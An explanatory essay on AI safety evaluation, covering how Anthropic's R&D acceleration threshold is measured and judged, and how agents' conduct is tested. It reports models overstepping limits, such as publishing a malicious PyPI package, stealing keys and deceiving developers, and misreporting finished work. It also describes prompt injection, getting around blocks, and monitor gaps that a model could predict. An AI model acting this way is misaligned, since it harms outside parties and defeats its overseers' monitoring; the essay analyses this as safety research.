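Anthropic also asked 18 employees whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its harness. Even if the 18 were a random sample, the true share of employees who think it already could might plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 27%. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with staff, as happened with the previous model. That may be right, but if a company follows up only on the alarming answers, the follow-up can lower the total but cannot raise it.

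People also find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR had expected speed to overstate value, and it saw some reason to doubt even the smaller figures. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's October polls, staff voting with emoji in the company's chat system said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

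Records of finished work don't rely on people's assessments of their own productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Kwa (2026) tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. In all of Kwa's economic models, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output. The calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling and conclusion. The assumption about conciseness looks especially weak, because if agents write twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase is half as large.

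### The slope of a capability index

More direct evidence comes from how quickly new models improve. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. If the best AECI score rose by 10 points a year until October 2025 and by 19 points in the following year, progress would be 1.9 times as fast.

Anthropic treats this slope as another rule-out measure. If progress has not sped up, AI is probably not speeding it up. This inference mostly holds, but a slowdown in something else, such as hiring, could offset a speedup from AI. If progress has sped up, Anthropic still has to find out why. Using the ratio also means assuming that ten points represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, which critics of such scales deny.

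The estimate also depends on which models are included. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which let METR include models the company never released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace. The internal models make that explanation much harder to defend. Including the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

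### Why doubled progress takes far more than doubled labour

Anthropic's policy distinguishes a doubling of progress from a doubling of researchers' productivity. Cotra roughly estimated how far apart the two might be.

A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on "compute multipliers", which are better algorithms and designs that get more out of the same computing power. Suppose each has been contributing two doublings a year, for a total of four. Progress at twice that pace would require eight. If computing power still contributed two, the multipliers would have to contribute six, three times as many as before. If the multipliers had been contributing four and computing power two, the multipliers would have to contribute ten, 2.5 times as many as before. Cotra's estimate is also 2.5 to 3 times, widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share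 of it are both uncertain.

To find these multipliers, researchers need time to think and write code, and computing power to run experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Without extra computing power, making two to three times as many discoveries would take four to nine times (2² to 3²) as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's guess for the autumn of 2026 is about ten times the labour.

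Weighting labour and experiments equally is a convenient assumption, and the answer is sensitive to it. The table shows how much labour would be needed if labour mattered more or less than experiments.

| Required speed-up in finding multipliers | Labour has 70% of the weight | 50% (Cotra's assumption) | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.7 times the labour | 4 times | 10 times |
| 2.5 times | 3.7 times | 6.3 times | 21 times |
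| 3 times | 4.8 times | 9 times | 39 times |

Every figure in the table is more than a doubling, but the range is too wide to put much faith in "ten". The gain is also larger than it sounds, because Cotra means that each researcher gets ten days of work done every calendar day, including the thinking and the meetings, not that each has ten assistants.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the same measure and calls even a fourfold gain very unlikely at that time. If both judgements were right when made, researchers' output rose enormously within months. Otherwise, AI may explain less of the faster progress than METR believes. The staff polls fit Cotra's estimate, but agreement between a rough model and an emoji vote is weak evidence.

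### From February to September 2026

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR reviewed the argument and did not think the evidence supported it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and answer options, and counted one missing answer as a no. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of Anthropic's evidence was not public.

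In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had improved faster than the previous trend. It attributed this to factors other than AI's help with research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the model may have been unusually large, or that Anthropic may have tuned it to the benchmarks in its own index. If size was the reason, the faster pace might not last.

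Anthropic's next risk report came out on 14 August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It kept its rating of the risk at "low", but seemed noticeably less confident in that rating, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

The private version, which METR read, was less reassuring. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two times. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. Mowshowitz notes that by late September, Anthropic was putting the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

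METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Working from figures in the private version, METR found that one leading indicator put the speed-up at 1.97 times. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not.

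Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's public wording was literally true, but it implied a margin that the company's own figures did not support. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, and that seems right.

### METR's study inside Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a broader study of Anthropic. Its team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. The team did not ask to try the unreleased models.

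Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were now improving on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3. The main analysis of the index gave a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

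METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of it, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

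The 80% estimate makes it harder to judge whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace would have been 1.2 without AI. Progress is then twice as fast as in the past but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. The policy mentions both comparisons, so a strict reader could say that the pace had not yet doubled. Cotra concluded from the same study that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

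Outsiders cannot settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details could show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious reason not to publish them, since doing so could worsen the danger the threshold concerns, but it does not explain why a regulator or a second evaluator could not see them in private.

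METR controlled its own conclusions, took no payment and could disclose where the redactions mattered. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work. These steps make the study more credible, but they do not replace having another team check the data.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

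*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Anthropic's models showed a similar speedup in late 2025, perhaps because the company got the same benefit later.

This fits several facts. METR itself thought factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, and when it included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. OpenAI's staff also have capable coding agents. If such agents were enough to double the pace of research, OpenAI's trend should have steepened a second time, but nostalgebraist saw no sign of this in the public scores. Unreleased models could change this result, as they did for Anthropic.

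METR would have to answer that AI is now sustaining a pace that other factors started, and it has evidence for that view, but the evidence is redacted. A late gain from a new training method should make the trend line steeper but leave it roughly straight, while a feedback loop should keep making it steeper. A year of data is too little to distinguish the two explanations well.

The shape of the line also matters because the policy requires that acceleration seem likely to grow. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats whether acceleration will grow as a separate question from how soon AI will automate research. Better models supply more research labour, but progress keeps accelerating only if that labour improves models enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Davidson takes METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation is closer, but only moderate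 evidence that progress would then keep accelerating.

### Meeting the threshold by expectation

In the first version of its IPO prospectus, on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In the 10 November version, it said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

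In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and reported that it did not seem close to replacing the research staff. These findings are compatible with the determination of 10 November, which rests on the expected pace of research across models, not on Mythos 5.2's own abilities.

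Including expectations in the threshold makes sense because the evidence lags. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year and the pace doubles. After three months, the index is 2.5 points above the old trend. If individual models often land two or three points off the trend, nobody can tell that the pace has changed. After a year the gap is 10 points and easy to see, but by then the company has had a year of faster research. The lag is even longer because the models being measured are the result of earlier work.

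A forecast, however, is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and forecasts were among the material it had redacted from METR's study. Still, a company trying to avoid its own threshold could have waited for better data, so Anthropic deserves some credit for ruling early. Zinner found no separate announcement of the ruling in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, which is odd for one of the most important results the policy has produced.

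Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Its plans for this threshold include recording all critical AI development activity and using AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems.

### How OpenAI and Google judge self-improvement

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical threshold if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

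A company whose progress had doubled could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold while remaining far below OpenAI's Critical level. It might well be past High, because if Cotra's estimate is roughly right, doubling progress requires much more help than one assistant per researcher. Both of OpenAI's levels also depend on what a model does for research, so benchmark scores are only indirect evidence of whether it has reached them. In June, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical, based largely on other benchmarks and the general trend. OpenAI's internal tests on its own research tasks are closer to actual research, but they don't measure how much faster the company is progressing.

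Google DeepMind's framework is closer to Anthropic's. It has one critical level for AI that can automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost, and another for AI that has substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates. An early-2025 version gave a doubling as an example, but the September 2025 version gives no number. METR's findings about Anthropic would probably count as substantial acceleration under that wording, but Google could call a doubling insubstantial without contradicting its policy.

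## Measuring what agents do when they are free to act

A company that hands its research to agents has to trust them to stay within limits that nobody is monitoring. The tests described so far mostly measure ability, so testers push the agent to do its best. In a test of conduct, testers let the agent choose how to act and record what it does. They use a different kind of test depending on whether the agent might do harm because its user asks for it, because a stranger has planted instructions in something it reads, or because it exceeds its permission while pursuing a harmless task.

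### Harmful requests with many steps

Suppose a user asks an agent to rob a pensioner. The agent must find out which bank the victim uses, build a copy of the bank's login page, write a convincing email and send it. If it does the first three steps but declines to send the email, a tester who only counts refusals would record a refusal, although the user could easily send the email themselves. If it agrees to everything but builds a page that doesn't work, the same tester would record a failure to refuse, although the attack harmed nobody. Testers therefore score completion as well, for example by giving a quarter of the marks for each step, so that an agent that stops before the last step scores 75% and one that refuses at once scores zero.

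An agent may score low on a harmful task because it is unwilling or because it is unable. Testing it on a harmless version of the task, such as the same four steps for a bank that wants to test its own staff, helps to distinguish the two. An agent that completes 90% of the harmless version and 5% of the harmful one is holding back. If it completes only 5% of both, it lacks the ability, and a more capable successor might be dangerous.

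OpenAI judges an agent's actions as well as its final message, using difficult examples based on real use. It found that GPT-6 Astra handled requests for help with fraud or planning a violent attack more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports Anthropic's February finding that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to misuse in some tests where they operated a computer. The models knowingly gave small amounts of help to efforts towards chemical weapons. A refusal rate can easily miss such help, because a model that declines most of a job may still do part of it.

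Criminals can also keep trying. In one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI counts a model as safe only if it gives no harmful help across a set number of attempts. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100.

Misuse that companies find among their customers is a reason to test agents on whole jobs. Anthropic (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and argues that AI adds more danger by speeding up every stage of a cyber attack than by developing exploits. A test of exploit development alone would miss most of the help AI gives attackers.

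### Instructions hidden in web pages and files

An agent reads much text that its user did not write, and the model receives that text through the same input as the user's instructions. An attacker can exploit this by hiding a command in a web page or a file, a technique called prompt injection. For example, an invoice might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the user's mailbox to a stranger.

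To test for this, evaluators plant such a command, give the agent an ordinary task and check whether it carries out the attacker's action. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that work. Evaluators should also check that the agent finishes the ordinary task, because an agent could resist every attack by ignoring all documents, but it would then be useless.

The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks, selected from the first months of 2026, that were meant to make the agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or send money. The estimated chance that at least one attack would work within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%. This figure can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's because it is an average over single attempts and the attacks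 were different.

Both figures are too high to be reassuring, because planting text takes little effort. If agents read 10,000 hostile pages and resist 99.79% of them, 21 attacks still succeed. Gray Swan's attacks also predate Astra's release, and someone targeting Astra would write new ones.

Hostile instructions can also come from other agents. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and a simulated message board whose notes urged them to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the notes in 52% of runs. Astra used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the notes.

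### Hard tasks with a forbidden shortcut

In the third kind of test, the tester gives the agent a very difficult or impossible task, leaves a forbidden way to finish it within reach, and counts how often the agent takes it. Nobody in the test wants any harm. OpenAI built a test like this after its agents broke into Hugging Face while working on the ExploitGym hacking tasks.

OpenAI chose some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and put a second copy of the flag on an internal server that was not part of the assignment. The server had a flaw that would let an ordinary user become an administrator, but exploiting it took too much work for an agent to do it by accident. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. The system card gives a rate of 55.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol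 at maximum thinking effort. It adds that Astra solved the assigned problem honestly 1.3% of the time, so Astra evidently failed nearly always but still left the server alone.

OpenAI's other tests of restraint gave less tidy results:

| What the agent faces | What counts as going too far | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model has blocked its command | Retrying the command or getting around the block | 5% | 0% |
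| An access warning or other barrier at work | Looking for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
| Office tasks with vague instructions and complicated permissions | Unapproved purchases, leaked data and similar harm | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same office tasks, with rules on when to ask the user | The same | 8.0% | 3.0% |

OpenAI designed these situations to provoke mistakes, so the rates are weak evidence of how often mistakes happen in ordinary work. The comparison between models is more useful. Written rules also helped GPT-5.6 Sol much more than Astra, which suggests that Astra already followed most of the rules without being given them.

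### What a zero shows

An agent may still do something it never did in testing. If it avoids a shortcut in all of 300 independent runs, testers can be 95% confident only that it takes the shortcut less than about 1% of the time. More runs without the shortcut would lower that bound, but only for the situation being tested.

OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to match the honeypot test, although its training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere. The zero is therefore decent evidence that Astra had learned something more general than how to pass this test. But the test covers only two planted services, and Astra's reasoning during it often considered whether the task was deliberately impossible. OpenAI warns against treating the result as proof that Astra respects every boundary. The test will provide weaker evidence about later models, because their developers will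 know about it and may shape their training around it, even unintentionally.

AISI's test of the same model shows that a rate of zero in one evaluation may not hold in another. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It wrote malicious code for an open-source project, invented identities to deceive the project's developers, and made honest contributions first to gain their trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it went out of scope in 2 of 500 runs.

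Astra's output often included remarks that the environment might be simulated, which it was, and AISI doesn't know how much this affected the model's behaviour. Even so, the two tests are similar enough that a reader who knew only OpenAI's result of zero would have badly mispredicted AISI's result. Changing the wording cut AISI's rate by a factor of 30, so testers need to try vague limits as well as clear ones.

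### Four real incidents and their replicas

Anthropic has a rare chance to compare staged tests with real misconduct. Between January and July 2026, its models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems in four incidents during hacking tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. They were not told which systems they could attack.

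In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic first took this as an honest mistake but later concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. When researchers replayed the run with stronger signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

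Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, recognising that its target was a real company but assuming that the company was part of the exercise. It engaged with the real system in 69% of unmodified replays and in 67% when researchers added a record showing that the business was years old. A notice forbidding access cut this to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was harmless reading. An explicit message from the operator cut it to zero. Like AISI's result, this suggests that clear limits restrain agents much more than realistic details do.

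Anthropic then built a simulated task whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, none of the released models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs.

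Anthropic warns against reading 82% as a real-world rate, because the software running the test was designed to draw out bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. This is little reassurance, because models can't reliably recognise when a situation is real. In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 gave the same excuse for an attack on real people.

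All four incidents involved agents working alone, but agents can also seek each other out, as they did before the Hugging Face break-in. In OpenAI's test with the forbidden server, GPT-5.6 Sol speculated in 43% of sampled runs about whether other agents were present and could be contacted. Astra did so in under 4% of runs and arguably tried to make contact in 0.2%. OpenAI acknowledges that its published tests do not cover unplanned contact between agents working for the same user.

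### Misalignment as a threat model

Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends on a model's access and skill. As a company's agents gain more of both, its argument that they are safe depends more on how they behave and on its ability to catch misbehavior. Anthropic makes this argument in a chapter of its risk reports, titled "Sabotage" in February and "Misalignment in High-Stakes Settings" in August.

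The threat model is an AI system that uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with work there in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight routes. An agent could deliberately do poor safety research or sabotage particular projects. It could plant backdoors for future models or poison their training data. It could copy itself out of the company or run unsupervised inside it. It could also undermine other AI developers or government decisions.

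For each type of misalignment, the August report in effect multiplies three things:

risk = chance that it exists × harm expected if it does × share of the harm that defences fail to stop

Known misalignment certainly exists, so Anthropic argues that it does little catastrophic harm and that staff would catch it. Anthropic considers unknown misalignment that appears in most situations very unlikely, because tests and internal use would probably have revealed it. It is less confident about unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations, which is harder to rule out. The conduct tests are also weakest at detecting this kind, since nobody knows which situations to stage.

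Much of the case assumes the models are not yet good at getting around oversight unnoticed. If they are good at it, finding no secret misconduct is poor evidence that there is none. The three factors would also no longer be independent, because a model that can fool the tests can probably fool the defences too.

Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" in August. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had rated it "very low, but not fully negligible". In April, Anthropic rated it very low but higher than for earlier models. In June, it corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5, which gave the rating as "low" where the main text gave it as "very low". Anthropic attributes the August change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests rather than to a measured rise in danger.

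The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, would be inclined to call the risk "medium" and notes that the terms seem to have no strict definitions. Without strict definitions, no test result could show that "low" was wrong, which is a serious weakness in a rating meant to guide decisions. thezvi also objects that ruling out eight routes does not rule out a ninth. The Hugging Face break-in supports this objection, since much of the damage was a by-product of agents trying to raise a score and required no plan to sabotage anyone.

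The report also covers Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had no plans to release it externally. Keeping it in-house does little to reduce this risk, because most of the eight routes begin inside an AI company.

### Rare behaviour and staged scenes

The worst behaviour may be too rare for an ordinary test to find. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. A tester who stopped at 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of missing this. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and a popular agent might do that many tasks in minutes.

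Testers usually respond by staging situations that make misconduct more likely. *Case studies of frontier models* by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, for example, describes simulations in which agents secretly changed code and helped users commit fraud. Such simulations can prove that a model is capable of a kind of misconduct, but not how often it will occur, because nobody knows how often real work contains the same pressures.

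Anthropic's incidents show how far the rate of harm in a replica can exceed the rate in the original tests. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which a model might have reached the internet. It found six runs in which a model attacked outsiders, or about one in 23,500. In the replica, Mythos 5 caused severe harm in 82% of runs. The two rates are compatible because the replica always included an impossible task and a forbidden way out, while the original tests did so only occasionally.

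Conduct tests often can't detect small differences between models that turn out to matter. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its way. The version without those tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving out those tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor conduct.

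Replaying real work makes a test less staged. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, removed the last step of each conversation, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce that step with simulated tools. Software then checked the results for serious misconduct, meaning actions that a user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 of Astra's attempts (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). In one flagged attempt, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

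OpenAI needed the large sample because with 1,000 tasks it would have expected about one flag for each model, too few to tell the models apart. The replays were also fairly realistic. When another model had to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

The improvement may still be smaller than it looks. The software flagged misconduct based partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than its predecessor's, so some misconduct could have gone unflagged because it was harder to detect. Replaying one step also can't reveal problems that build up over a long run, and Anthropic's incidents developed over 10 to 34 hours of work.

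### Evidence from real use

A company can monitor agents doing real work, where nothing is staged, the consequences are real, and there can be millions of tasks. But nobody knows the right answers in advance. A tester who plants a forbidden shortcut can check whether the agent took it, while the company sees only what its monitors flag.

In *Agents of Chaos*, a live study, twenty volunteer AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had real tools, and sometimes tried to mislead them. The agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and sometimes reported finishing work they had not done. The eleven published cases show what can go wrong but not how often.

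Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's agents has much wider coverage, though with gaps. According to thezvi's account of the August report, one monitor checks all written reasoning from the most common agent tools, and another checks a quarter of the potentially consequential actions in common coding tools. The share checked is as low as 0.2% for much of the other tool use inside the company. After further filtering, researchers read about 50 transcripts a week. The filter removes most false alarms, but in two of Anthropic's trials it also removed most of the real misconduct the first stage had caught. The report concedes that a model aware of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps.

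Anthropic used the incidents to check this system against known misconduct. Its offline monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI attack, because the model's references to a simulation led the monitor to treat the attack as simulated too. It flagged about 50% when the model's reasoning was hidden from it. In another incident, however, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not identified the harm in its reasoning. Companies should therefore run their monitors both with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either version flags something.

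Those monitors did not cover the tests where the incidents happened. The office of US Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that the company began its review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic later found the fourth incident, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for even longer. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

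That is good evidence that such attacks are rare, but it depends on one of Anthropic's own models to detect them. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident periods.

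## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

Someone has to judge from scores, transcripts and monitoring records whether a model has crossed a threshold. The easiest conclusion to defend has been that it has not yet done so, and developers have usually based that conclusion on rule-out tests. A model's failure on such a test supports the conclusion only if the test is clearly easier than the dangerous real-world task and the testers got close to the model's best performance.

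### How much twenty failures rule out

Suppose an agent makes 20 independent attempts to take over the backup server in the ransomware example and fails every time. Its true success rate, p, could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that fits the result at 95% confidence, the testers set the chance of 20 failures in a row to 5%:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A success rate of 14% is far above the 5% trigger in that example. If an attacker ran such an agent another 20 times, the chance of 20 more failures would again be 5%, so the attacker would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Longer series of failures rule out more:

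| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance of a success in 20 further attempts at that rate | Chance in 1,000 further attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 64% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 63% |

To be confident that an attacker's chance of success is below 5%, testers need about 58 failed runs for every attempt the attacker can make, or about 1,170 runs for 20 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168, and at that price 1,170 runs would cost almost $200,000. Counting failures is therefore a poor way to rule out a danger when attempts are cheap enough for an attacker to make many.

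Testing the agent on a task easier than the dangerous one works much better. Suppose an attack has five stages and the agent fails 20 attempts at the easiest one. Its success rate at that stage is at most about 14%. If the other four stages are at least as hard and the results are independent, its chance of completing all five is at most 0.139^5, or about 1 in 19,000. Even 1,000 attempts would give an attacker at most about a 5% chance of success.

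This reasoning fails if a person could do the tested stage for the agent, or if that stage is easy for people but hard for the model. For example, Mythos Preview's early failure on the Cooling Tower range gave little evidence about its ability to complete the later stages.

More runs also can't make up for a poor set-up. Suppose the testers think there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous skill, and a 10% chance that their harness would hide it completely. However many failures they see, there is still about a 9% chance that the model has the skill (0.05 ÷ 0.55). Lowering that figure requires better elicitation, because a hidden skill produces the same failures as a missing one.

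### When models pass the easy tests

Failing an easy test suggests that a model can't do harder tasks, but passing doesn't show that it can. Suppose every model past a threshold passes a certain test, and the testers think a new model has a 50% chance of being past it. If only 5% of models below the threshold pass, a pass raises that chance to about 95%. If models have improved so much that 80% of those below the threshold pass, a pass raises it to only about 56%. The test is then close to saturation, and a pass is weak evidence that the model has crossed the threshold.

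Anthropic reached this point with its quick biology tests and its research tasks. A developer can then build a harder test, rely on weaker evidence such as expert opinion, or assume that the model has crossed the threshold. A harder test is the best option, but it may not last, as AISI found with Zero Energy.

### Room for progress before the next test

A finding that a model has not crossed a threshold has to stay true until the company tests again, so the model needs to be some distance below the threshold. The changelog in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy describes an earlier rule for when to test again. From October 2024, the company planned a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency), or after six months of improvements to a model following its main training.

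If a company triples both its training compute and its algorithmic efficiency in a year, its effective compute grows ninefold, and it reaches a fourfold increase in about seven and a half months. At twice that pace, or 81-fold growth in a year, it gets there in less than four months. A rule that requires a new test at each fourfold increase therefore brings the next test forward when progress speeds up, unlike a fixed date. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy uses dates for its risk reports, but it also requires a separate analysis when the company releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

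The size of the margin depends on the pace of progress and the measurement error. Suppose the trigger is a 40-hour time horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 3.2-fold in six months, so a model should be below 12.6 hours when the company tests it. METR's usual estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, would just pass. But the confidence interval went up to 40 hours, so the model might already have been at the trigger. A careful developer would require the top of the interval to be below 12.6 hours.

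Even that margin is enough only if progress is steady. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so nobody could have predicted from its score that GPT-6 Astra would succeed every time.

### Assuming the threshold is crossed

When a company can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it can act as if it has. Anthropic did this for biology in May 2025. That December, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra before it had concluded that the model was Critical.

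The case for such precautionary rulings is that wrongly ruling a model safe would do much more harm than applying unnecessary safeguards. If it would do 50 times as much harm, the company should apply the safeguards whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 2%. Few tests of a frontier model could show that the chance is that low.

Unnecessary safeguards can block legitimate biologists and security researchers, and a company that always assumes a threshold has been crossed has less reason to find out what its models can do. A precautionary ruling is also easiest to make where the safeguards already exist, which may be why companies use it selectively. Anthropic makes such rulings for known weapons but not for novel ones, although the evidence is ambiguous for both. Safeguards for novel weapons would have to cover a wider set of uses.

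Anthropic has taken a similar approach to its risk ratings. According to ai.rud.is, when the company raised its misalignment rating to "low" in August, it acknowledged that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Readers could understand the change only because Anthropic explained it. Companies should state whether a ruling reflects what they found or what they could not exclude.

### The risk left after safeguards

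A model's abilities do not by themselves determine how dangerous it is to release. Anthropic released one model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. They have identical weights and therefore the same underlying capabilities, but Fable 5 has more extensive filters. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and limited Mythos 5 to invited partners. A capability threshold alone could not justify treating them differently.

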